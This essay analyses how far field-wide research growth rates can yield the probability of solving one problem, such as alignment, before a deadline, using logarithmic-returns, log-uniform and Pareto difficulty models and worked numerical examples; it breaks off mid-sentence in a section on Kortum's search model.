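# From research growth rates to the probability of solving an AI safety problem in time

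## Research growth rates and the chance of solving a safety problem in time

Economists who study research usually measure it one field at a time. They compare how fast something the field works on improves, such as the number of transistors on a chip or life expectancy, with the number of people and the amount of money behind it. People who model AI safety, the work of keeping advanced AI systems from causing serious harm, instead need the probability that somebody solves a particular problem before a particular date. Both numbers describe what research effort achieves, so a reader may hope to calculate one from the other.

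Medicine gives a simple example of the field-wide number. In *The law of logarithmic returns* (2015), Owen Cotton-Barratt, then at the University of Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, supposed that funding for medical research grows 3% a year and that the research adds about six months to healthy life expectancy every decade. That is about 0.6 months a year, so each 3% increase in funding adds about 0.6 months. Cotton-Barratt wanted figures like this for deciding how much to invest in different fields.

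The calculation assumes logarithmic returns, so each doubling of the total effort so far adds the same benefit. At 3% growth a doubling takes about 23 years, so in this example each doubling adds about 14 months of healthy life. Logarithmic returns also explain how life expectancy can rise linearly while funding grows exponentially, because the total grows by the same percentage each year and each such increase produces the same gain.

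Research effort is the resources that go into a field, in researchers or money, and cumulative effort is the total to date. The output measure is the continuous quantity that a growth study tracks, which in the example is healthy life expectancy. Its growth rate is its proportional rise per year. If a chip holds 100 million transistors one year and its successor holds 135 million the next, the growth rate is 35%. (Life expectancy rises in fairly even steps, so people usually quote its rise in months or years per decade.) Research productivity is the growth rate divided by the number of effective researchers, which is how many researchers the field's spending would pay for. If crop yields grow 2% a year with 1,000 researchers and still grow 2% a year with 2,000, research productivity has halved. Nicholas Bloom and his co-authors found declines of this kind in several mature fields.

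Even the field-wide number is less certain than it looks. Giving What We Can's *How valuable is medical research?* (2014), a post from an organisation that promotes effective giving, sets out an earlier version of Cotton-Barratt's calculation. Life expectancy was rising by two years a decade. Research accounted for an unknown part of that rise and also improved people's quality of life. Cotton-Barratt's median guess for its total contribution was half a quality-adjusted life year (QALY, a year in full health) per person per decade. The plausible range was 0.15 to 1.5, which means a year's research would add between about 0.2 and 1.8 months. The rise in life expectancy has also slowed. Maastricht University's *Why the more we tackle ageing, the more it matters* reports that European life expectancy rose 3.4 years a decade during the twentieth century and only 2 years a decade since, while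 the American rate fell from 2.93 years to 0.73.

The number can guide a funding decision even though it is rough. Cotton-Barratt estimated that a year of medical research produces about 2 million QALYs. He multiplied that by 33 because a discovery keeps helping people in later years, though its advantage over what others would have found anyway shrinks by 3% a year. He guessed that the world's yearly research effort was worth $600 billion, and dividing this by the total QALYs gave about $8,500 per QALY, with a 90% range of $2,000 to $36,000. Britain's National Health Service typically pays up to about $50,000 per QALY for treatments, so he could argue, without knowing which diseases the money would cure, that rich countries spend too little on medical research.

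### One disease by one date

We can't infer the chance that researchers will cure a particular disease, such as Alzheimer's, by 2040 from the overall rate of medical progress alone. Even if a cure would add three months to average healthy life expectancy, which is what medicine gains every five years in the example, the cure need not be about five years of work away. The next three months could come from better blood-pressure drugs, safer surgery and earlier cancer screening, with Alzheimer's patients no better off. Healthy life expectancy could rise by six months a decade for a whole century whether a cure arrived next spring or never. If the disease were rare, a cure would hardly change the average, so the record would look much the same with or without it.

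A question about one problem needs its own vocabulary:

- The success threshold is the point at which a problem counts as solved, with no credit below it. If a regulator licenses a vaccine only when it prevents at least half of infections, a vaccine that prevents 40% leaves the problem unsolved.
- Difficulty is the cumulative effort at which researchers would solve a given problem. Usually nobody knows it beforehand: a cure for Alzheimer's might take another 50,000 researcher-years or another five million.
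- The deadline is the date after which a solution comes too late. A flood barrier that engineers finish in March does nothing for the houses that a storm destroyed in January.
- The success curve gives the probability that researchers solve the problem, as a function of the effort they spend on it. It might stand at 8% after 2,000 researcher-years and 23% after 8,000.

Cotton-Barratt had set out a model of this kind in *How to treat problems of unknown difficulty*. He assumed that a problem stays wholly unsolved until cumulative effort reaches its difficulty, at which point researchers solve it completely. For anyone who knew the difficulty, the success curve would be a single step from zero to one. Nobody does know it, and spreading one's belief over many possible difficulties turns the step into a slope. The cases he had in mind are those where one cannot even guess the order of magnitude,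 which he put roughly as follows: no tenfold range of difficulty deserves more than 30% of one's belief. For these he proposed a log-uniform distribution, which gives equal probability to each doubling of difficulty between a lower bound x and an upper bound y. The chance of success by the time people have spent z is then

log(z/x) / log(y/x).

With x at 1,000 researcher-years and y at 10 million, each doubling of effort adds about 7.5 percentage points to the chance of solving the problem, and 8,000 researcher-years give a 23% chance. Lowering x to 100, to allow for the problem being easier, raises the chance for the same 8,000 researcher-years to 38%, and neither calculation uses a growth rate.

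The slopes of the two logarithmic curves come from different sources. The slope of the medical curve, 0.6 months per 3%, comes from records of spending and health and a guess about how much of the improvement research caused. The slope of the success curve depends on how wide a range of difficulties someone considers plausible. Cotton-Barratt also distinguished the two cases. His argument for logarithmic returns across a field assumes many separate problems, none of them dominant. He suggested that the single-problem model may work better where one discovery matters far more than the next biggest.

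### Why safety models need a date

Most research loses some value if it is finished late, but it is still useful. In his work on the cost-effectiveness of research, Cotton-Barratt reasoned that if we do not do a piece of research now, somebody will generally do it later. Extra work today therefore lets people have the solution sooner, and its value comes from that additional time. He allowed for exceptions, such as breaking a cipher to read one message when nobody expects to need the technique again.

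Some researchers think that alignment, which means making an AI system pursue what its developers intend, is also an exception. In their view, people must solve it before very capable systems arrive, because a capable system with the wrong goals could do irreversible damage. Eliezer Yudkowsky argues in his 2022 essay *AGI Ruin* that ordinary science can take as long as it needs and try again after a failure, whereas alignment has to work in time and on the first critical try. If he is right, a research programme that has done nine tenths of the work when such systems arrive may have achieved very little. Many people disagree, and Transformer's *No, alignment isn’t solved* reports that one researcher left his safety job because he expects current strategies to be enough.

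A deadline can also matter when progress is smooth. Gan (2026), in *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines*, models an AI company under a regulator who makes two promises. One caps the hazard rate, which is the chance per month of a catastrophe given that none has happened yet. The other limits how late each new level of capability may arrive, so that a rival does not take the lead. Safety knowledge builds up gradually in the model, and each equal addition halves the hazard rate. In Gan's numerical scenario, the final AI system's hazard rate without protection is about 57 times the cap, so the company needs roughly 5.8 halvings. At the productivity Gan assumes for safety research, this takes at least 17 months, even if the company uses all its computing power for it. The schedule allows 30 months. If safety research is less than 57% as productive as Gan assumes, no plan can keep both promises,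 and even at 57% the company would have no computing power left for development.

The model has no point at which safety is solved, but the regulator's cap creates a threshold, since the company either has enough safety knowledge by the date or does not. The outcome then depends on how much protection a month of safety research provides, which Gan says nobody has measured in units of hazard. He fitted his value to the judgments of the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, and a companion paper, *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute* (Gan 2026), describes its numerical results as a scenario built from risk judgments. The missing measurement also matters for current policy proposals. Gan cites an argument by Dario Amodei, the head of the AI company Anthropic, that slowing the growth of capabilities could give a year or two more for alignment and testing. The value of that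 time depends on how much it raises the chance of being ready.

### How logarithmic returns reached safety work

In 1978 the philosopher Nicholas Rescher observed that first-rate scientific discoveries were arriving at a steady pace while resources grew exponentially, and he inferred that returns to resources must be logarithmic. Cotton-Barratt started from a theoretical model instead, and came across Rescher's work only after deriving his prediction. He then applied the logarithmic curve to AI safety in *Allocating risk mitigation across time* (2015). He argued that because we have very little idea how hard AI safety is, the chance of success should rise roughly with the logarithm of the resources that people devote to it before they need a solution. An extra unit of work then adds a chance of success inversely proportional to that total.

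He used this to compare preparing for advanced AI within 20 years with preparing for it 20 to 70 years out. Five to eight colleagues estimated each parameter. Their median guess was that the later scenario is several times as likely but would attract ten times as much work in total, which under the one-over-total rule cuts the value of extra work on it by a factor of ten. Extra work on the early scenario came out about three times as valuable. A second model, in which work today attracts more work tomorrow, favoured the later scenario by about half. He called both models crude.

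The assumption later spread. In a talk on how to choose problems, Cotton-Barratt (2016) defined tractability as the share of a solution that a given percentage increase in work delivers. Holding that share constant gives logarithmic returns. The grantmaker Open Philanthropy has since written that it tends to treat returns to its grants as "logarithmic by default", according to the Effective Altruism Forum post *Pareto distributed opportunities imply isoelastic utility*. The post traces this default to Cotton-Barratt's model and suggests that it may have been chosen partly for convenience. It also notes that Open Philanthropy chose a flatter curve for GiveWell, a charity evaluator. Doubling spending halves the value of the next dollar under logarithmic returns, but cuts it by about a quarter under the GiveWell curve.

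The 2015 argument used no measurements of safety research. It started from ignorance about how difficult a problem is, and its examples from medicine and industry supported a related claim about whole fields. That claim may also not fit a field as young as AI safety was then. Cotton-Barratt expected the logarithmic pattern to fail at the very beginning and very end of a field. He cited Roland Wagner-Döbler, who compared the number of first-rate contributors with the total number and found a logarithmic relation in mature fields but a square-root relation in new ones. Under a square-root relation, each doubling of the total adds more first-rate contributors than the doubling before. Cotton-Barratt was unsure how well a count of contributors measures progress.

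Getting from 0.6 months per 3% to the chance of solving a particular problem by a particular date therefore takes further assumptions. The task is to find out which assumptions are needed and whether growth data constrain them. Statisticians call a quantity identified if enough of the data would determine its value. Another hundred years of records on spending and health would make the estimate of 0.6 months more precise. It is much less clear that they would do the same for the estimated chance of solving Alzheimer's by 2040, or that any record of a field's growth could do so for the chance of solving alignment by a given date.

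## What must be assumed to turn a growth rate into a probability

We can use a growth rate to estimate how far a field will move by a given date. The chance of solving a problem by that date also depends on how far the field has to move, which is a separate fact. A formula that contains both distances makes it easier to see where each number would have to come from.

### Building the formula

Let R_0 be the cumulative effort today and R_T the cumulative effort at the deadline T. Under logarithmic returns, output rises between the two dates by

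b × ln(R_T / R_0)

where ln is the natural logarithm and b is the slope, meaning the gain in output each time cumulative effort grows by a factor of about 2.7. In Cotton-Barratt's medical example a 3% increase in effort adds 0.6 months of healthy life expectancy, which makes b about 20 months.

Steady percentage growth in effort gives steady yearly gains, so anyone who expects effort to keep growing as before can estimate future progress without the slope b, by multiplying the past annual gain by the number of years left. The slope matters when growth in effort is about to speed up or slow down, as it usually is when someone is deciding whether to fund a field.

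Let d be the distance from today's output to the success threshold. Researchers solve the problem in time if output rises by at least d by the deadline. Nobody knows d for an unsolved research problem, so a modeller has to assign probabilities to its possible values. Let F(x) be the probability that d is at most x. With a known deadline, the chance of success is F(b × ln(R_T / R_0)).

Usually the deadline is uncertain as well. The modeller works out the chance for each possible deadline, multiplies it by w(T), the probability that the deadline falls at T, and adds up the results. There may also be some chance q that no amount of effort would solve the problem, in which case F describes only the cases where some amount would. The whole formula is

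P = (1 − q) × Σ w(T) × F(b × ln(R_T / R_0))

where Σ means a sum over the possible deadlines.

Suppose b is 1 and cumulative effort grows 35% a year. After ten years it has grown twentyfold, and output has risen 3 units. If the threshold is equally likely to lie anywhere from 0 to 10 units away, a ten-year deadline gives a 30% chance of success. A five-year deadline gives 15% and a twenty-year deadline 60%. If the three deadlines are equally likely, the overall chance is 35%, and a 20% chance that the problem has no solution lowers this to 28%.

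To use the formula, a modeller has to make seven assumptions:

1. The output measure tracks what success requires.
2. The threshold lies where F puts it.
3. Success is all-or-nothing, with no credit for getting close.
4. The slope b, which usually comes from another field, also holds for this problem.
5. Effort follows a particular path from R_0 to R_T.
6. The deadline has the probabilities w(T).
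7. The chance that no effort suffices is q.

Economists have decades of records from mature fields such as semiconductors, agriculture and medicine. These records are much more relevant to some of the seven assumptions than to others.

### The measure and the threshold

Solar power shows how hard it is to pick the right measure, even with excellent records. Farmer and Lafond (2015), in *How predictable is technological progress?*, collected cost histories for 66 technologies, including solar panels, whose price per watt fell by a factor of about 2,330 between 1956 and 2013. They forecast the price of panels but not when solar electricity would become cheaper than any particular alternative, because its full cost also depends on installation, interest rates, sunshine and eventually storage, and they lacked consistent records for the rest of the system. Their television records have a similar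 gap, since the data cover only cost and the sets also improved dramatically in quality.

A research problem can have the same gap. In the Global Priorities Project's *How to treat problems of unknown difficulty*, Cotton-Barratt pointed out that a single sub-question may carry essentially all the difficulty, in which case progress on the others helps very little. The count of answered sub-questions could then rise for years while the hard one stayed open. Data from mature fields can't rule this out for a new problem, because they show only that some quantity improved, often one chosen because it was countable.

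Even if the measure is the right one, a growth record covers only a field's past progress. We can infer one thing about the threshold from it, which is that the threshold is still ahead if people would have recognised success and haven't seen it. For a solar panel, the remaining information comes from the price of the competing product. There is no such price for an Alzheimer's cure or for alignment, so modellers choose F by judgement. For instance, they may use the log-uniform model of difficulty, which amounts to spreading d evenly over an interval.

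The all-or-nothing assumption makes a large difference near the threshold. If output rises 3 units and the threshold is 4 units away, P is zero. If partial progress had proportional value, the same work would achieve 75% of the value of a full solution. When a reader asked Cotton-Barratt whether technical progress is realistically all-or-nothing, he agreed that it isn't always. He also treated difficulty as one fixed number, although luck and the quality of resources vary. He believed that allowing for this variation would change his expectations little.

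Smooth growth in a mature field is little evidence, if any, for partial credit. In *Areas of endeavour*, Cotton-Barratt produced a roughly smooth curve for a whole field from a collection of problems that each bring no benefit until solved, because the jumps average out across many problems. We would therefore see a smooth record of life expectancy whether progress against each disease came gradually or all at once.

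### How far output will rise

Growth studies are most useful for estimating the slope, since they measure how output responded to effort in some field, but their results vary widely. In Farmer and Lafond's records, costs fell by about 57% a year for DNA sequencing, 39% for transistors, 10% for solar panels and 2% for milk, while the cost of nuclear electricity rose by about 14% a year. Anyone who borrows a rate for a safety problem has to say which of these the problem resembles, and I don't know of a principled way to decide.

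The choice of technologies adds a bias. Farmer and Lafond wanted to study technologies that improve, so they sensibly dropped the 13 of their 66 technologies whose improvement was not statistically significant. But a modeller who takes a typical rate from the remaining 53 assumes that the new problem resembles the technologies that improved.

These are also rates per year, whereas b is a rate per unit of logarithmic effort. Chips are the best-known case where economists have measured both growth and effort. *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?* (Bloom, Jones and colleagues, 2020) estimated that keeping up the doubling of chip density takes more than 18 times as many researchers as in the early 1970s. If density doubled twenty times over that period and cumulative effort also grew eighteenfold, b is about 5, in units of the natural logarithm of density. For medicine, b was about 20 months of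 healthy life. Neither number can be applied to alignment until somebody has chosen a measure of alignment and converted the number into that measure's units.

The formula depends on b only through the ratio of the rise to the distance. If b doubles and every possible threshold moves twice as far away, P stays the same. So a modeller who borrows a slope from semiconductors also needs a distance in the same units, and semiconductor records don't contain the distance to a solution of a different problem.

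Estimating b is hard even within a single field. *Estimating Idea Production* (2024), a survey of methods for measuring how research inputs turn into ideas, lists poor data, misidentified models and strong correlations between inputs and outputs as reasons why the estimates can be very uncertain or unreliable. Correlation is a problem because, if effort and output both rise steadily for forty years, the data fit a large b, but they fit a small b equally well if discoveries in neighbouring fields supplied the rest of the improvement. Extra funding would have a different effect in each case.

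The slope may also change as a field ages. Cotton-Barratt modelled a field in a spreadsheet, with 100 equally valuable problems, each 5% harder than the one before, and researchers working on all the unsolved ones at once. Under logarithmic returns, the value of an extra unit of work halves when total resources go from 1,000 to 2,000. In the spreadsheet it fell by a factor of only 1.4, because effort became concentrated on the few problems left. With 200 problems the factor was 1.9. He doubted that this matters often, since real fields tend to find new questions as they grow.

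The path of effort is easier to discuss because output depends on the logarithm of effort, so an error in forecasting effort causes a proportionally smaller error in output. In the running example, if effort grows tenfold by the deadline instead of twentyfold, output rises 2.3 units instead of 3, and the chance of success falls from 30% to 23%. A large change in spending still matters. If the field's annual budget froze at its first-year level, cumulative effort would grow only 4.5-fold in ten years, output would rise 1.5 units, and the chance of success would be 15%.

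Bloom and his co-authors found across industries, products and firms that mature fields grew steadily while research effort was rising. Projecting a past growth rate forward therefore assumes that spending on research will keep rising too. But as Cotton-Barratt noted, a field's share of the economy can't grow exponentially without limit.

For a young field, the starting point R_0 may be the bigger problem. Adding 1,900 researcher-years multiplies cumulative effort by 20 in a field that has had 100, but by only 2.9 in a field that has had 1,000, and the rise in output drops from 3 units to about 1.1. Whether alignment looks more like the smaller field or the larger one depends on how much earlier work on machine learning, verification or ethics we count as alignment research. Records from fields that have grown steadily for decades don't help to settle how much to count, because recent work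 makes up most of their total and the starting point hardly matters.

### The date and the possibility of failure

Historical series on crop yields or chip density involve no deadline, since there was no year after which a better crop was worthless. They therefore can't inform w(T), and a modeller has to use a forecast from another source, such as a forecast of when very capable AI will arrive.

Replacing the deadline forecast with its average can give the wrong probability of success. Suppose the deadline is equally likely to be in 5 years or in 20, output rises 0.3 units a year, and the threshold is known to be 4 units away. Output rises 1.5 units by the early deadline and 6 by the late one, so the chance of success is 50%. By the average deadline of 12.5 years, output has risen only 3.75 units, so a modeller who used the average would calculate a 0% chance of success.

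Each deadline also needs its own assumption about how research effort grows. Fast progress in AI might both bring the deadline forward and persuade governments to spend more on safety. If effort grew 80% a year in the five-year case, output would rise almost 3 units, about as much as in ten years on the ordinary path. But companies in a hurry might instead move their researchers off safety. Records from fields that had no deadline can't show which is more likely.

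The last assumption is the probability that no amount of effort would be enough. A logarithmic curve has no ceiling, so it eventually crosses any finite threshold, but many real growth curves level off. The curves in *A Bertalanffy-Richards growth model perturbed by a time-dependent pattern* (2024) never reach a threshold above their ceiling. Before such a curve starts to flatten, it may look much like one with a higher ceiling, so a long run of good years is weak evidence that the threshold is within reach.

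Cotton-Barratt's model assumes that the task is possible. One reader of the post asked how long to practise a levitation spell from Harry Potter before expecting it to work. Cotton-Barratt acknowledged the assumption and replied that without it, one should multiply by the probability that the task is possible. This probability is the factor (1 − q) in the formula.

He thought that one can generally use today's best estimate of q without worrying about how it will change. But over a long programme it can change a lot. Suppose a problem has a 20% chance of being impossible and, if it is possible, its threshold is equally likely to fall anywhere from 0 to 10 units of progress. After 3 units without success, the chance that it is impossible rises to 26%, and after 9 units to 71%.

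### Why growth data leave the probability open

More data on past effort and output wouldn't pin down P, because the distribution of those data doesn't depend on where an uncrossed threshold lies. It depends on the slope, the path of effort and random variation, so two people can disagree about the threshold and still expect the same records. *Multi-Threshold Sampling* (2026), a signal processing paper, calls a parameter globally identifiable if no two of its values ever produce the same distribution of recorded data. By that definition, an uncrossed threshold is not globally identifiable from past effort and output.

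Take the running example and suppose that the data are perfect, so that everyone agrees output will rise 3 units by the deadline. Then:

- with the threshold at 2, the chance of success is 100%;
- with the threshold at 4, it is 0%;
- with the threshold spread evenly from 0 to 10, it is 30%.

The same construction works for any slope above zero and any probability p. If the distance to the threshold is half the rise by the deadline with probability p, and twice that rise otherwise, the chance of success is exactly p. With several possible deadlines, probability p goes on a threshold closer than the smallest rise and the rest on one beyond the largest. The argument would still hold after another century of growth data, provided that the field hadn't crossed the threshold.

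Smooth beliefs leave the probability as free to vary as these two-point beliefs do, which a reader could reasonably call contrived. If the threshold is equally likely to lie anywhere from 0 to L, and L is larger than 3, the chance of success is 3/L. That is 50% if L is 6 and 5% if L is 60, and neither value of L is absurd for a problem that nobody has solved. Narrowing the answer requires information about L that growth rates don't provide, for instance from how similar problems turned out.

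The value of extra work also depends on where the threshold is. Doubling cumulative effort adds about 0.7 units to the rise. If the threshold is spread evenly from 0 to 10, this adds 7 percentage points to the chance of success. If the threshold is at 2 or at 4, it adds nothing, and if the threshold is at 3.5, it takes the chance from 0% to 100%. For given beliefs about the threshold, though, a steeper slope b can't make success less likely.

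### Changing the scale

Whether a field seems to improve exponentially or in a straight line often depends only on the scale used to measure its output, not on how close it is to a solution. Suppose a chip has 100 million transistors, the count grows 35% a year, and the threshold is one billion. The count grows exponentially, but its natural logarithm starts at 18.4 and rises by 0.3 a year, so the logarithm's growth rate starts at 1.6% and falls. On either scale, the chip reaches the threshold in 7.7 years.

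If the logarithm of density rises by b × ln(R_T / R_0), then density is multiplied by (R_T / R_0)^b, so reaching a given density takes the same effort in both versions. Cotton-Barratt used a similar idea to argue that new drug approvals in the United States, which have risen in a roughly straight line, and Moore's law, the exponential growth in chip density, may come from the same underlying process. The process gives a line when breakthroughs add to the number of drugs and an exponential when they multiply efficiency. Research productivity therefore depends on the scale used to measure progress, and a low figure doesn't show that a threshold is far away.

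One mistake is to treat a change of scale as a change of forecast. Whether growth is linear or exponential, however, does affect when output reaches a given level. *Do Mature Economies Grow Exponentially?* (2016) argues that post-war growth in rich countries has been linear, and cites an analysis that found linear growth in 15 of 20 countries and exponential growth in the other 5. An output of 100 that is growing by 2 this year reaches 200 in 50 years if growth is linear, and in 35 years if it is exponential. If solving a problem requires an output of 200 within 40 years, success is therefore certain under exponential growth and impossible under linear growth.

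The other mistake is to convert output to a new scale without also converting beliefs about the threshold. If the threshold is equally likely to lie anywhere from 0 to 10 units on the logarithmic scale, a rise of 3 units gives a 30% chance of success. On the ordinary scale, that range runs from 1 to about 22,000 times today's output, and the same rise takes output to 20 times today's. If the modeller now treats every point in that range as equally likely, the chance of success falls to about 0.1%. An even spread expresses a different belief on each scale, so it isn't a neutral way to represent ignorance, and growth data don't determine which scale to use.

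### When growth data would constrain the answer

Growth data can still give the probability that a field will reach a target by a given date, if the target is at a known point on the measured scale and the trend continues. Farmer and Lafond worked through such a case, comparing solar panels with an imaginary competitor that cost a third as much in 2013 and on average gets no cheaper.

In one forecast of solar costs, the logarithm of cost follows a random walk with drift. Each year's value is last year's plus an average change plus a random shock, and the shocks accumulate, so the forecast becomes less certain the further ahead it goes. Solar costs had fallen about 10% a year, with typical yearly shocks of about 15%. At that rate solar matches its competitor's price after 11 years, and the chance of being cheaper by then is one half. If the competitor's price is fixed, the formula gives a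 chance of about 10% after 5 years and 78% after 20.

In this case the distance is known and all the uncertainty is in the rise, which growth data measure. Farmer and Lafond could also test the method by forecasting each technology from many past dates, using its previous five annual changes, and comparing the forecasts with what happened. Over 6,391 forecasts up to 20 years ahead, the errors grew with the horizon about as the model predicted, once Farmer and Lafond had allowed for shocks that carry over from one year to the next. They set the size of that carry-over partly to match the errors, so the agreement is slightly weaker evidence for the model than it would otherwise be. At horizons beyond about 11 years, progress tended to be slightly slower than forecast.

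One assumption is that the trend will continue, and there is some historical support for this. Farmer and Lafond's forecasts held up reasonably well despite several sudden changes of trend in their data. But they had chosen technologies that improved over the whole period. A modeller at the start of a new field doesn't know whether it will turn out like solar panels or like nuclear power, for which American cost forecasts were too low by a factor of about three for several decades.

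We can use upper and lower bounds on the threshold instead of an exact value. If we knew only that the threshold was between 2 and 5 units away, a forecast rise of 6 units would mean success and a rise of 1 unit would mean failure. The outcome would be uncertain only if the forecast rise fell between the bounds. Tighter bounds are more useful, but people disagree by orders of magnitude about how difficult alignment is.

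A regulator could set a known threshold, like the cap on the monthly risk of catastrophe in Gan's model. Records of how quickly safety research had lowered that risk would then be direct evidence about the chance of meeting the cap. To get those records, someone would have to measure the risk of a catastrophe that has never happened, and do so every month for long enough to see a trend.

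## Models that link a field's progress to the chance of solving one problem

A field's growth record doesn't show how much progress is needed to solve an open problem. A modeller can still estimate the probability of solving it by adopting a theory of how research succeeds, and economists and forecasters have proposed several. Some of these theories don't use the field's growth rate. Others use it to set one input, but they also need a second, equally important input from another source.

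### One problem of unknown difficulty

Cotton-Barratt's log-uniform model starts from a person's beliefs about a single problem. He meant it for questions that people need to answer only once and can't compare with tasks of known difficulty. He didn't mean it for tasks like proofreading a book, because we know roughly how long a page takes.

A curve can represent someone's beliefs about a problem's difficulty, on a scale where every doubling takes up the same width. Someone who can't guess the order of magnitude will have a wide, smooth curve, probably with one hump. In his Global Priorities Project post, Cotton-Barratt replaced the hump with a flat box from x, the lowest plausible difficulty, to y, the highest. In his example, the box was never wrong by much more than a factor of two over the central range. The box has width ln(y/x) and area 1, so the part to the left of z has area ln(z/x)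 / ln(y/x), which is the earlier formula for the chance of success.

Most problems that people ask about already have some failed effort behind them. If researchers have spent z and would have recognised a solution, the difficulty must be above z. We therefore cut off the box to the left of z and scale up the rest until its area is 1 again. The chance of success by the time total effort reaches a larger amount z′ is then

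ln(z′/z) / ln(y/z).

The lower bound x drops out, so the only judgement left is how much effort the hardest plausible case would need, as a multiple of the effort so far. Suppose cumulative effort grows 25% a year, which adds 0.223 to the numerator every year. If the hardest plausible case needs 1,000 times the effort so far, the denominator is 6.9 and the chance of success is 16% in 5 years and 32% in 10. If it needs only 10 times the effort so far, the chance is 48% in 5 years and 97% in 10.

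Disagreements about y matter less when y is far above the effort so far. Raising the effort needed in the hardest case from a thousand to a million times the effort so far only lowers the chance of a solution in the first five years from 16% to 8%. This helps because few people could defend an exact value of y. The 25% in the example is the growth rate of effort, and the formula doesn't include the growth rate of output.

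Cotton-Barratt gave two cases in which the flat box is a poor approximation. In the first, a task combines a part of unknown difficulty with a repetitive part that will certainly take 1,000 units of work, so the total difficulty cannot be below 1,000 and many plausible values are just above it. In the second, a slow, reliable method would take 100,000 units and the only question is whether somebody will find a quicker one, so beliefs about the difficulty have a spike at 100,000.

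He also pointed out that we often know a solution isn't imminent. An extra $100 for nuclear fusion won't produce a working reactor today, although the formula gives it a small chance. He thought this made little difference to the value of extra funding, but it can matter a lot when there is a deadline. In the example with a factor of 1,000, if researchers can see that no solution will arrive before effort has doubled, which takes about three years, the chance of success within five years falls from 16% to 7%.

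### The Pareto version

The box has a hard right edge, and people may not want to commit themselves to one. Cotton-Barratt described an alternative that Benja Fallenstein and Alex Mennen had proposed for the difficulty of building general-purpose AI. Someone who knows nothing about the scale of a problem should have beliefs that look the same in any units, and this requires a power law. After z units of failed effort, the result is a Pareto distribution, in which the chance of success by z′ is

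1 − (z/z′)^α.

The shape parameter α determines how quickly the chance of needing much more effort falls off. The next unit of effort has a chance of α/z, compared with 1 / (z × ln(y/z)) in the box. Both are inversely proportional to the effort so far, so the two models agree closely at first if α equals 1 / ln(y/z). For a factor of 1,000, that is 0.145. They separate later, as these chances for effort growing 25% a year show:

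| Beliefs about difficulty | 5 years | 10 years | 20 years | 30 years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Box, up to 1,000 times the effort so far | 16% | 32% | 65% | 97% |
| Pareto, α = 0.145 | 15% | 28% | 48% | 62% |
| Pareto, α = 0.5 | 43% | 67% | 89% | 96% |

Under the box distribution, each failed doubling makes the next more likely to succeed, until success is certain at the right edge. Under the Pareto distribution, every doubling has the same chance of success however many have failed, about 10% when α is 0.145. The choice between the two hardly matters for a deadline ten years away, but it does matter over thirty years. Over that longer period, someone who is sure where the box's right edge lies needs a reason for it.

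Neither theory determines the value of its parameter. Cotton-Barratt found it hard to see how to derive α from first principles and hoped to estimate it from a broad class of problems people have already solved. He suspected that the width of the box would be easier to guess, because it is a statement about effort. The Pareto distribution also implies that the problem is solvable and that there is a real chance of solving it at any minute, though neither need be true.

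### Where the field's logarithm comes from

Cotton-Barratt's law of logarithmic returns is about a whole field, and he derived it differently. He assumed that the field has many problems whose difficulties are spread fairly evenly over several orders of magnitude, and that harder problems don't bring systematically larger or smaller benefits.

Suppose there are 10 problems that take about 1 unit of work each, 10 that take 10 units, 10 that take 100 and 10 that take 1,000. If researchers start with the easiest, the four batches need 10, 100, 1,000 and 10,000 units of work in turn. Each batch brings about the same total benefit, but total effort has to grow about tenfold to complete the next one, so the field has logarithmic returns. With n problems for each factor of 2.7 in difficulty, starting at difficulty D_0, the number solved by total effort R is n × ln(1 + R/(n × D_0)), which is close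 to a pure logarithm once R is large.

The order of work affects this less than one might expect. If researchers knew every cost and benefit, they would start with the problems that had the highest ratio of benefit to cost. These ratios also spread over several orders of magnitude, so much the same argument applies. If researchers knew nothing, they would work on everything in parallel. Cotton-Barratt expected real researchers to fall between these two cases. In his spreadsheet of 100 problems, parallel work solved 16 after 200 units of total effort, 58 after 1,000 and 81 after 2,000. An extra unit of work was worth about a quarter as much at 1,000 units as at 200, compared with a fifth if returns were exactly logarithmic.

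The field's curve and the single problem's curve have the same shape, but the first comes from how difficulty varies across problems, and the second from one person's uncertainty about how hard that problem is. Either can exist without the other. If every problem in a field took exactly 10 researcher-years and researchers solved them one at a time, output would rise in a straight line, even if an outsider had no idea how hard any of them was. If difficulties varied widely and everybody knew them, output would follow a logarithm, but each problem's success curve would be a step from 0 to 1.

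### Treating the safety problem as a random draw

We can link a field's progress to the chance of solving one problem by assuming that the problem is a random draw from the field's open problems. Its chance of being solved in a given period is then the number of problems the field solves in that period divided by the number open at the start. Suppose a field solves 5 problems each time its total effort doubles. If 50 equally hard problems are open, meaning that nobody can tell which will be solved first, each has a 10% chance of being solved during the next doubling. If 5,000 are open, each has a 0.1% chance.

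A field with 50 open problems that solves 5 per doubling of effort will solve them all in ten doublings, which multiply effort by 1,024. This is almost the same as setting the upper bound y in the log-uniform model to 1,000 times the effort so far, and both give about a 32% chance of success over ten years of 25% annual growth. So the number of open problems sets the maximum effort needed in this model, as y does in the log-uniform model.

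A field's growth record shows how quickly its output rises. If each solution adds a known amount to output, we can use that record to work out how many problems the field solves. The record doesn't list the problems that remain open, and their number may not be fixed, since Cotton-Barratt expects that fields usually find new questions as they grow.

In his spreadsheet, the same output from the field gives very different chances of solving a problem, depending on which problem it is. When effort doubles from 1,000 to 2,000 units, researchers solve 23 of the 42 problems still open, so a problem picked at random from the 42 has a 55% chance of being solved. The chance is 100% for the easiest and zero for the hardest.

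A safety problem such as alignment may not be a typical research problem. People talk about alignment as one problem partly because it has remained unsolved, so it may be harder than the average open question in machine learning. But an important problem can also attract more than its share of the work. Cotton-Barratt conjectured that when researchers know the benefit of solving each problem but not its difficulty, the best plan is to work on all of them at once, in proportion to their benefits. Under that plan, a problem worth ten times as much as each of the others would get ten times as much effort, and its chance of being solved would be well above average. We don't know which effect is larger, and we can't find out from output data, because they don't record how the field divided its effort among problems.

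Cotton-Barratt excluded fields in which one discovery dominates, because total benefit jumps when somebody makes that discovery. For these he preferred the single-problem model, or perhaps a hybrid of that model and the law. Many people who worry about alignment think of it as one problem whose solution matters more than everything else in the field. If they are right, his exclusion covers alignment and the law doesn't apply to it.

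### Search for better ideas

In 1997, the economist Samuel Kortum published a model of research as a search, in which researchers draw ideas at random from a distribution of quality. An idea is useful only if it beats the best one so far, called the frontier. The growth rate of research enters the calculation because it affects how many ideas researchers draw over time.

Suppose the chance that a draw has quality above v is v^(−k), a Pareto distribution with tail exponent k. A large k means that outstanding ideas are very rare. After N draws, we expect one draw above N^(1/k), so the frontier will typically be near that level. Now let researchers make another N draws, which doubles the cumulative total. Each new draw has a chance of m^(−k)/N of being more than m times as good as the typical frontier. The chance that at least one of the N new draws manages it is about

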